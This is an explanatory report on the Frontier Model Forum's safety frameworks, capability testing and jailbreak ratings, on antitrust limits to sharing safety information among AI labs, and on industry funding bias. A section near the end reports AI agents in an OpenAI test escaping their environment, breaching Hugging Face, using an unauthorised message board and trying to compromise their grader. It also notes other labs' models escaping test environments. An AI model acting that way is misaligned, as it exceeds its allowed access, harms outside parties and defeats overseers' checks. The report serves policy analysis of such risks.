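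Open procedures can take years, and large companies often have the most influence over them because they can pay staff to attend the meetings. The Forum published its first four technical reports in under four months, between April and August 2025. Because frontier AI changes so quickly, an imperfect report now may be more useful than a standard in three years.

The Forum does not claim to have written standards. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum says it is describing current and emerging practices because prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It does, however, report an "emerging industry consensus" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), based on discussions among its member firms. It is useful to know that six companies broadly agree, but a standards body would require more than that to call something a consensus.

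### Frontier AI frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Under a frontier AI framework, a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum lists the framework's main parts as the risks the developer will look for, the thresholds that trigger action, the tests for whether a model has reached them, the safeguards that follow, and the rules for who decides.

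The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework. METR published an introduction to such frameworks at about the same time.

The idea spread after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including all six of today's Forum members, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and no government could enforce them.

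By June 2025, more than a dozen companies had published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). METR found measures to reduce deployment risk in all 12 of the frameworks it compared, but capability thresholds in only nine, including those of all six Forum members. A framework without such thresholds may still contain sensible precautions, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when the company has to take them.

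Judging by the dates, the Frontier Model Forum played a smaller part in these frameworks than the "key role in pioneering" them that it claims in its annual report. Two of its members and METR had set out the idea before the Forum published anything on it. The Forum's brief on the components of a framework came out in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit but early enough to help companies that were still writing theirs for the Paris deadline. The Forum also hosted an event on harmonising frameworks at the Paris summit.

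### What the reports recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's first technical report covered capability assessments. The Forum announced three more, on risks and thresholds, safeguards, and outside assessment, and later added the report on cyber risks.

The Forum recommends frameworks for dangers with four features: the model adds to what existing tools make possible, the harm could be severe and widespread, the harm could be sudden or irreversible, and there is a credible way for it to happen. Its members broadly agreed on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system that rapidly improves itself. Each member's framework covered at least two of them.

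The Forum is much less specific about how much risk is acceptable. A company that counts only marginal risk could relax its safeguards once a rival releases an equally dangerous model, while a company with a fixed standard would keep them. The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members handled this problem in mid-2025:

- Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.
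- OpenAI could also adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. It had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.
- Google warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
- Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information already available.

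The Forum did not choose between these approaches. It suggested that companies could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that baseline is. This would make it harder for one company to have weaker safeguards than the rest, but the baseline would still fall if they all relaxed their safeguards together.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers five kinds of protection. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, detect and block misuse, control who has access, or help outsiders such as governments to defend themselves. The Forum acknowledges weaknesses, including that someone may be able to restore "unlearned" knowledge by training the model further on a small dataset. It recommends several layers of protection, but does not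 prescribe a combination or a minimum level of effectiveness. Each developer chooses its protections according to its circumstances, including its target for remaining risk.

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can check the developer's own tests, apply different methods to see whether the conclusions hold, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. It suggests that checking the developer's tests may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model close to one might also benefit from different methods. The Forum also advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets and limits leaks, but the developer would usually decide what is necessary, and an assessor may not know what to ask for.

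The Forum sets no rule on how often a company should use outside assessors, who should pay them or whether the public should see their findings. Its report on third-party assessment also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the open-ended assessments. That may be useful as an internal check, but employees depend on the company in ways that outsiders do not.

The cyber report is the most concrete because the Frontier Model Forum lists its members' thresholds side by side in it. The table paraphrases some of the main thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

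| Firm | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, from start to finish |
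| Microsoft ("high") | Give low-to-medium skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high") | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets |

The Forum sees two common concerns about cyberattacks, which are that models could help people with little expertise and that attacks could run without a human. But firms' thresholds differ. A model that helped a fairly unskilled attacker write destructive malware but could not run an attack alone might reach Microsoft's "high" level without meeting Meta's test for automated break-ins. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" help, which makes companies' decisions harder to compare.

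The members also choose different tests. The report gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that they have cited in cyber evaluations. It links seven of these to only one member firm each, and none to all six.

### A worked example: testing for dangerous capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is the best guide to how companies test a model before deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards. They typically test whether the model could help with CBRN weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or do AI research by itself. Some also test whether it can deceive people and undermine their control.

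The Forum describes three types of assessment, which take increasing amounts of work:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one the company has already assessed, mostly through automated benchmarks. It can take days.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. It can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up.
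- A threat simulation has people or AI agents attempt a safe version of a large part of an attack, from beginning to end. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests that companies need not run one for every model.

A developer planning a biology-capable model might first estimate whether it will be powerful enough to need a full assessment. The Forum suggests that a company could use a computing threshold to exempt smaller models without specialised abilities, but it gives no number. During training, the developer can watch a few benchmarks for unexpected jumps. If the results look unremarkable and the model seems weaker than an earlier one that was safe to release, the relative assessment may be enough.

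#### When to test

When companies need to test a model depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, so companies can test for it close to release. They need to test earlier for autonomous or deceptive behaviour, which could cause harm while the model is still inside the company, and for capabilities that a hostile state could exploit by stealing the model during training.

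The Forum also allows companies to begin limited releases while testing continues, if early signs suggest minimal risk. This is reasonable when the company can withdraw the model quickly, but, as the Forum points out, it offers less protection against sudden harm.

#### How to draw out the model's abilities

A weak test can make a capable model look safe. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance from the model that a realistic attacker could get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates these tests of maximum capability from safeguard evaluations, which measure what users can get out of the model with its protections in place.

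For the biology model, the developer would keep a version that seldom refuses requests. It might train that version further on the relevant tasks, write better prompts, and give it software tools and more computing time to reason. The Frontier Model Forum recommends these steps because even attackers with modest resources can often get past a released model's refusals. It also recommends testing a version very close to the final product and leaving a margin for improvement, since users often discover better techniques within months of a release.

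The developer still has to decide how much effort to put into testing. The Forum advises matching that effort to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. A developer that imagines an amateur with a free account will do less testing than one that imagines a well-funded laboratory, and may get a more reassuring result.

#### How to read the result

Imagine that expert virologists score 60% on a troubleshooting test, novices score 20% with the internet, and novices score 45% with the new model:

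- Gap between novices and experts: 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points
- Part of the gap closed by the model: 45 − 20 = 25 points, or 62.5%

The Forum offers expert performance as one natural reference point. If novices using the model still perform well below experts, a developer can take this as evidence that lack of skill still hinders attackers, and might pass the model. Another developer could decide that closing more than half of the gap between novices and experts is already too much. The Forum's report gives no cut-off, and it notes that the expert standard assumes that people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk.

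A model can clearly pass and still pose a risk, because the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck or an attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. Threat simulations avoid some of these problems, but they can be too small to detect a real effect, as the Forum-funded laboratory trial with novices was.

Relative assessments, like marginal-risk comparisons, can miss a large increase that builds up through many small ones. The Forum responds that many developers set in advance an increase in performance, or a length of time, that triggers a fuller assessment. It doesn't say how large the increase or how long the period should be.

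The report is much more useful for designing a test than for deciding what to do with the score. The Forum says so, and leaves to future work detailed guidance on when capabilities become concerning enough to need extra safeguards.

### The jailbreak rating framework

The Forum's rating framework for cyber jailbreaks is closer to a tool people can use directly. Version 1.0 is meant for AI developers, security researchers and policymakers. The Forum still plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. A common scale requires at least this consistency.

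It may also show how a member's practice becomes shared guidance. Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity framework that it had been developing with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity project. According to SecurityBrief UK, it scored capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The Forum's four categories are almost the same: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Anthropic may have supplied the starting point for the Forum's version, or the same specialists may have worked on both. The Forum's announcement credits several member firms and doesn't mention an earlier draft.

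### Best practice or current practice?

A sceptic could say that the companies describe what they already do and call it best practice, and the reports partly support this objection. The Frontier Model Forum presents its capability report as a field-wide perspective, but explains that the developer practices in it are mainly those of its members. Many of the reports' recommendations are optional. For example, some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before a test so that they cannot adjust them afterwards to get a convenient answer. The Forum explains the benefits but adds that this "may sometimes be undesirable", because evaluators often discover flaws in a test while running it.

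The Forum also tends to write "some developers" without naming them, so readers can learn that a precaution exists but not which of the six companies take it. Companies that fall behind therefore face little embarrassment. The published thresholds are a welcome exception.

The Forum's defenders can reply that nobody else had written this down, which is largely true of the working details. An outsider would have struggled to find out how long companies spend on a bottleneck assessment, or how they decide which training runs to examine. The claim is less true of the underlying ideas, because the Forum's listed sources include METR's guidelines on elicitation, lessons from the UK's AI Security Institute, a RAND paper on biological benchmarks and NIST's draft guidance on misuse.

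The reply is a good reason to publish the reports, but a weaker reason to call their contents best practice. To support that label, the Forum would need evidence that one method detects dangers that another misses, and it seldom compares its members' methods in this way. Its descriptions can still help others make the comparison. For example, a standards committee choosing common cyber tests could start with the Forum's list of benchmarks and ask why the companies use such different ones.

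### What standards bodies and lawmakers have taken up

An official text can cite a Forum report, or use the same words, even if the report had little influence on it. Officials may cite a source to support a decision they had already made, and the shared wording may come from a third text that both drew on. Better evidence would be a record showing that an agency changed its draft at the Forum's request, or an account from someone who helped write the official text.

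The Forum may have influenced a NIST draft. In September 2024, it asked NIST to clarify its position on marginal risk, and NIST gave the idea more emphasis in its second draft in January 2025. But supporters of openly released models had pressed NIST on the same point, so the Forum's comment may have made no difference. NIST also influenced the Forum, which used that second draft as a source for its capability report three months later.

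The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, carries more legal weight. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the safety chapter must write a "Safety and Security Framework" that covers many of the same topics as the Seoul frameworks. METR (2025) wrote an example of such a document, drawing mainly on the code and partly on its own survey of company policies. The overlap makes it likely that company practice influenced the code, but the independent experts who drafted it could read the companies' frameworks without the Forum's help. The Forum's members also split over the code, with Meta refusing to sign and the other five signing.

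California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they set thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. The Forum's reports cover the same subjects. The Forum changed its usual term from "frontier AI safety framework" to "frontier AI framework" between April and June 2025, a few months before the law passed, but Meta had already given its own document that name in February. The Forum also drew on the draft report of a California expert group on frontier AI, and the bill's author drew on the same group's work.

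California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic economic damage than the Frontier Model Forum does, which suggests that legislators did not simply copy the industry's definition. The Forum describes such damage as tens of billions of dollars. SB 53 covers risks of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

SB 53 may still give the Forum's reports an indirect legal role. The law requires a developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company could cite a Forum report as evidence of these practices, even though the report did not go through an open standards process. A regulator could use the same report to ask why the company had ignored a precaution that its competitors take. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect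 in January 2027, could allow similar uses. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely.

The California law also requires a company to comply with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that skips a bottleneck assessment may break the law if its framework says it will run one before every major release, but probably not if the framework says only that it "may" run one "where appropriate". Such phrases are common in the Forum's reports, where they reflect scientific uncertainty, but a company that copied them into its framework would leave the state fewer promises to enforce.

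## How can rival companies share safety information without breaking competition law?

Rival AI companies can generally share technical warnings about flaws and attacks without breaking US competition law, as long as they leave out their commercial plans and each decide independently how to respond. The legal risk grows when they agree on what to do next, and is greatest when they agree to delay their products. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement seems to be relatively low-risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started a dispute about the riskier kinds of agreement by asking the US government for a waiver.

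### The March 2025 agreement

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, 20 months after its own launch. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed. All six member firms signed. They can share three kinds of information:

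- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Firms can share details of likely attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

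Information about capabilities is the most commercially sensitive of these. If a company warns its rivals that an unreleased model has become much better at hacking, it also reveals something about its next product.

The Forum has published only an outline of how members share information. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The scheme is voluntary, so Anthropic can choose whether to share it. If the jailbreak fits one of the three categories, Anthropic can use the Forum's legal and technical arrangements to share it confidentially with the teams at other member firms that work on the problem. Google's engineers could then use it to improve their filters, but Google could not use it to advertise its model as safer.

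The Frontier Model Forum set out nine permitted uses of shared information in a May 2026 brief, all limited to safety and security. They include threat detection, model testing, safety research and incident planning. These limits are sensible but hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model behaves cannot forget it when working on the next product.

The agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum's staff read the items, whether a firm can warn some members and not others, or what happens to a firm that misuses a warning. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a discussion on the website GreaterWrong, made the same complaint about enforcement. The commenter still thought a private channel could be useful, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send sensitive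 safety work to other developers but not publish it.

Governments and the public do not receive items under the agreement. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments and intends to run a pilot with other frontier AI companies. A member can still brief officials on its own.

### What the companies have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about growing a virus. It has not published how many items members have shared, how many each firm contributed or how quickly they arrived.

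In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. The claim is plausible, since a company that learns of a working jailbreak has good reason to fix it, but it doesn't indicate whether a few warnings were useful or hundreds. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, and the number that led to a fix, without helping an attacker.

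The best-documented exchanges took place before the agreement. The Forum arranged briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse of its models, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. These exchanges were easy because the companies were already willing to make the information public.

A more contentious use may have started in 2026. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese groups that copied their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A blog post for business customers, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, says the companies were using the Forum to share detection methods and information about customers who broke their terms of service. The post relies on press coverage, so the Forum's role is likely but not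 well established.

Sharing technical signs of a copying campaign could fit the agreement's threat category, at least if the copiers had gained access without permission. It would also protect the companies' sales. The legal risk would rise sharply if the firms also agreed which customers to refuse, because a joint refusal to deal can be an illegal boycott. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the companies' arrangement but told Semafor's conference that his team monitored such matters in AI.

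### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually delay its own product for any reason, but it may violate the Act if it agrees with a rival that both will delay. The agreement need not be written, because a court can infer one from what the companies said and did.

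Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits to it. An exchange of information usually falls under this test. It is more likely to be lawful if the information is technical, and less likely if it is current, private and useful for predicting what a rival will charge or sell.

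The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applied this approach to cybersecurity in 2014. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details such as attack signatures and defenses, rather than prices, costs, output or business plans. Congress added a temporary exemption for sharing cyberthreat information in 2015, but wrote it with attacks on computer systems in mind, so it may not cover information about a jailbreak that gets biology advice out of a chatbot.

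Companies cannot avoid the law by passing information through a third party. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July 2026 revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates by using the same pricing software. The court relied on allegations that the hotels supplied current, private data and knew their competitors did too. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier, so the law is unsettled. For the Forum's members, what they send probably matters far more than sending it through a non-profit.

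The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research projects and standards bodies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, calls this protection only partial. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to the work it covers. If the group has also notified the two agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. For a loss of $50 million, the difference would be:

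- Without notification: $50 million × 3 = $150 million
- With notification: $50 million

The Act would probably help the Forum very little as a standards body. To qualify, the Forum would need the open procedures used for consensus standards, which it does not appear to have. Even then, the Act would protect the Forum but not the companies taking part. A joint research project by the members would have a better chance of protection. However, the Act excludes most agreements that restrict what the participants sell, so it would not protect an agreed delay.

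### From a shared warning to an agreed delay

The table compares three things the member firms might do together. The ratings are rough because the details of an arrangement can change the result.

| | Share a vulnerability | Agree on a common test | Agree to delay releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firms exchange | Technical details of a flaw | Test methods, and perhaps scores | Release plans |
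| What each firm still decides alone | Whether and how to fix it | Whether to release the model | Very little about timing |
| Likely effect on customers | Safer products | Easier comparison, but possibly fewer suppliers | A longer wait for better models |
| Legal risk | Low | Moderate | High |

#### Sharing a vulnerability

Suppose Microsoft finds a prompt that makes several companies' models write working malware. It sends the prompt to the other five members, and each fixes its own model. Customers lose nothing, and the firms still compete on price, quality and speed.

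Microsoft could create a problem by sharing more than the others need, such as the launch date of the model in which it found the flaw. Who receives the information can matter too. Companies outside the Forum, such as xAI, might remain exposed to an attack after all six members had fixed the flaw that allowed it. Companies generally have no duty to help their rivals, but Mondaq's analysis advises them to consider whether a safety arrangement shuts others out. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members would reduce this risk and make more models safer.

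#### Agreeing on a common test

The firms might next agree to run the same virology test before every major release. Many industries have common tests, and this one could help customers and regulators compare models. But the firms could choose a test that a start-up cannot afford or that suits their own products. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

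The arrangement is legally safer if anyone can use the test and each firm decides alone how to respond to its score. If the members agree not to release any model that scores above 60%, they have jointly limited what customers can buy, which is close to agreeing to delay releases.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a contract to test each other's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). It would cover models already on sale, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data. These limits would reduce the competition-law risk because neither company would learn much about the other's future products. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that developers test one another's models before release. Such tests could prevent more harm, but they would also reveal much more about a competitor's upcoming products.

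#### Agreeing to delay releases

Now suppose all six firms agree not to release a more capable model for six months. Safety researchers would gain time to study the existing models, but customers would wait longer for better ones, and each firm would have less pressure to cut prices or improve its service. A court could see the pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is among the most serious violations of section 1.

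A sincere concern for safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price for work. It argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's contributors thought the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing a loss of competition against benefits such as safety.

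The companies could reply that the delay makes their products better, or that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, both of which benefit competition. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead had already argued, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of antitrust action could deter companies from demonstrably beneficial cooperation. The Forum's year of legal work before the 2025 agreement is a small example, since lawyers had to define limits for even the easiest kind of sharing.

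### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would require government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He did not think officials had to join the companies' discussions, but he said they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

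Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded three days later at a Georgetown University event. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation could keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let the existing companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of Cohere, made a similar objection. Cohere also has a commercial interest, because as a smaller developer it might have to follow rules its larger rivals had agreed among themselves.

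OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said on the same day as Ferguson that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver for the companies to discuss safety, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Indian Express. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Sam Altman made a similar point on X. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

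Lehane and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, which are often already lawful. Amodei's plan also included limits on the pace of development, which are probably unlawful. The phrase "safety conversations" left it unclear whether Amodei wanted protection only for the talks or also for any resulting agreement.

#### A waiver, an exemption or guidance

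A federal agency can promise not to sue, or publish guidance on when it would. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter, in which it tells a company whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. None of these prevents a state or a customer from suing, although a court may find an agency's view persuasive. Only Congress can create an exemption that would stop private lawsuits.

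On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused the companies of an illegal agreement to slow down, made largely on the day Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

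The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak so far. Altman and the others endorsed a general idea in public, and the reported allegations include no agreed dates or limits. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. A federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers could face the same difficulty. They could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release later in September, but OpenAI said the model had failed the company's safety tests.

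#### What the agencies have done

The Justice Department was more open to the companies' concerns than Ferguson. On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, who then ran its antitrust work, said the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. According to Perfil, he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said nobody had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

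Two former officials also thought an exemption was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. In November, most contributors to the collection from the Chamber, a large business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption, though several wanted guidance. The Chamber did not name the contributors or say how many held each view, so the collection is more useful for its arguments than as a survey of opinion.

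By early December, the agencies do not appear to have issued guidance for AI safety work. They were already revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo of 3 December, but the memo covers how companies should control their use of AI and comply with existing laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company needs no waiver if it takes those steps alone.

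The most useful next step would be a business review letter on a specific plan, such as a common test with a fixed set of rules. The companies would have to say exactly what they wanted to do, and the Justice Department would have to answer publicly. A plan to delay releases would be much harder to approve, and Congress would probably have to decide on it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Holland & Knight's guide, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and hundreds attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

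OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026, give the main dates:

- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports.

The public therefore learned about the attack from the victim, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it. The detailed reports came 37 days after that. It does not seem to be public whether OpenAI privately warned the other Forum members in the meantime, or whether the Forum had any role. Without that information, we cannot judge whether the agreement succeeded or failed in this case.

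The agreement's design has some limits. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so it could not have been warned through the members' channel. The channel also depends on a company knowing what its models have done, and OpenAI did not know for about a week. A warning after 20 July could still have helped the other members. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic and Meta confirmed in September that their models had escaped from test environments, although some of those escapes may have happened before July.

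The agreement would probably have covered such a warning under capabilities of concern. Antitrust law probably would not have prevented the warning, because OpenAI could have explained how the agents got out and how to detect similar behaviour without mentioning prices or release dates.

OpenAI also paused some of its model training after the breach. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI could lawfully pause on its own, but it had no assurance that its rivals would not use the time to get ahead. A promise from Anthropic and Google to pause for the same length of time would have provided that assurance, but asking for one would have created a serious antitrust problem.

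## Does industry funding bend the work?

Industry money probably affects which questions the Frontier Model Forum asks and which recommendations it leaves out. There is little evidence that it has made the Forum's technical findings wrong. Companies in other industries have paid for safety bodies that worked well, and for at least one that helped mislead the public for decades. The better ones had either a regulator's backing or both funding from outside the industry and the freedom to publish bad news.

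### Capture, sponsorship bias and four ways money can act

Regulatory capture happens when regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can turn it to their own advantage. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who rely on companies for information may gradually come to see a problem as the companies do. The worry about the Forum, which is not itself a regulator, is that it could help its members capture one.

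Sponsorship bias is the tendency of research to favour whoever paid for it. It can occur even when every researcher is honest, because a funder can influence research in several ways:

- **Choice of questions:** An AI company could pay for studies of hackers and none of whether its own safety team can stop a release.
- **Design:** It could choose a flattering comparison, or test a safeguard against feeble attacks.
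- **Publication:** It could release good news quickly and leave bad news in a drawer.
- **Delay:** It could cite sound research as a reason for governments to wait for more.

Readers with the right training can often spot a badly designed study, but it is much harder to notice that a question has gone unstudied because nobody funded it.

### Drug trials

Medicine offers the best measurements of sponsorship bias, because trials are numerous and fairly similar, and their reports usually name the funder. Researchers compare industry-funded trials with other trials of the same type of drug. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, they treat industry money rather like a drug whose effects they want to measure.

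*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 such papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often, though only six papers had looked at this. Reported harms showed no clear difference.

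Standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random, did not explain the gap. A company can run a trial properly and still get a favorable result, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the gap without any distortion. A careful methods section in the Forum's work is therefore only partly reassuring.

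Animal research on statins, a type of heart drug, is an exception. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, the studies without industry money reported larger benefits. The conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance. One plausible explanation for the smaller estimates in industry-sponsored studies is that a company needs accurate animal results before it pays for expensive human trials. An AI developer also needs accurate results when it uses a virology test to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it has more reason to slant them when it writes for regulators or the public.

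### Tobacco

American cigarette makers founded the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, soon after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer. Over the next four decades it gave hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers, many of them at respected universities. A board of scientists reviewed the ordinary grants, and the recipients could publish their results. But much of the work concerned the general biology of disease and had little bearing on whether cigarettes caused it. The companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" without going through that board.

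In a survey published in 1991, nearly all the Council's grant holders agreed that smoking causes serious disease. The companies' money had evidently not bought their opinions, but it let the companies say that research was continuing and the question was still open. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had committed fraud over the dangers of smoking and that the Council had been part of it.

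Freedom to publish did little good here because the industry controlled the research questions and the public message. The Council had no outside funder who could object, and no regulator then had much power over cigarettes.

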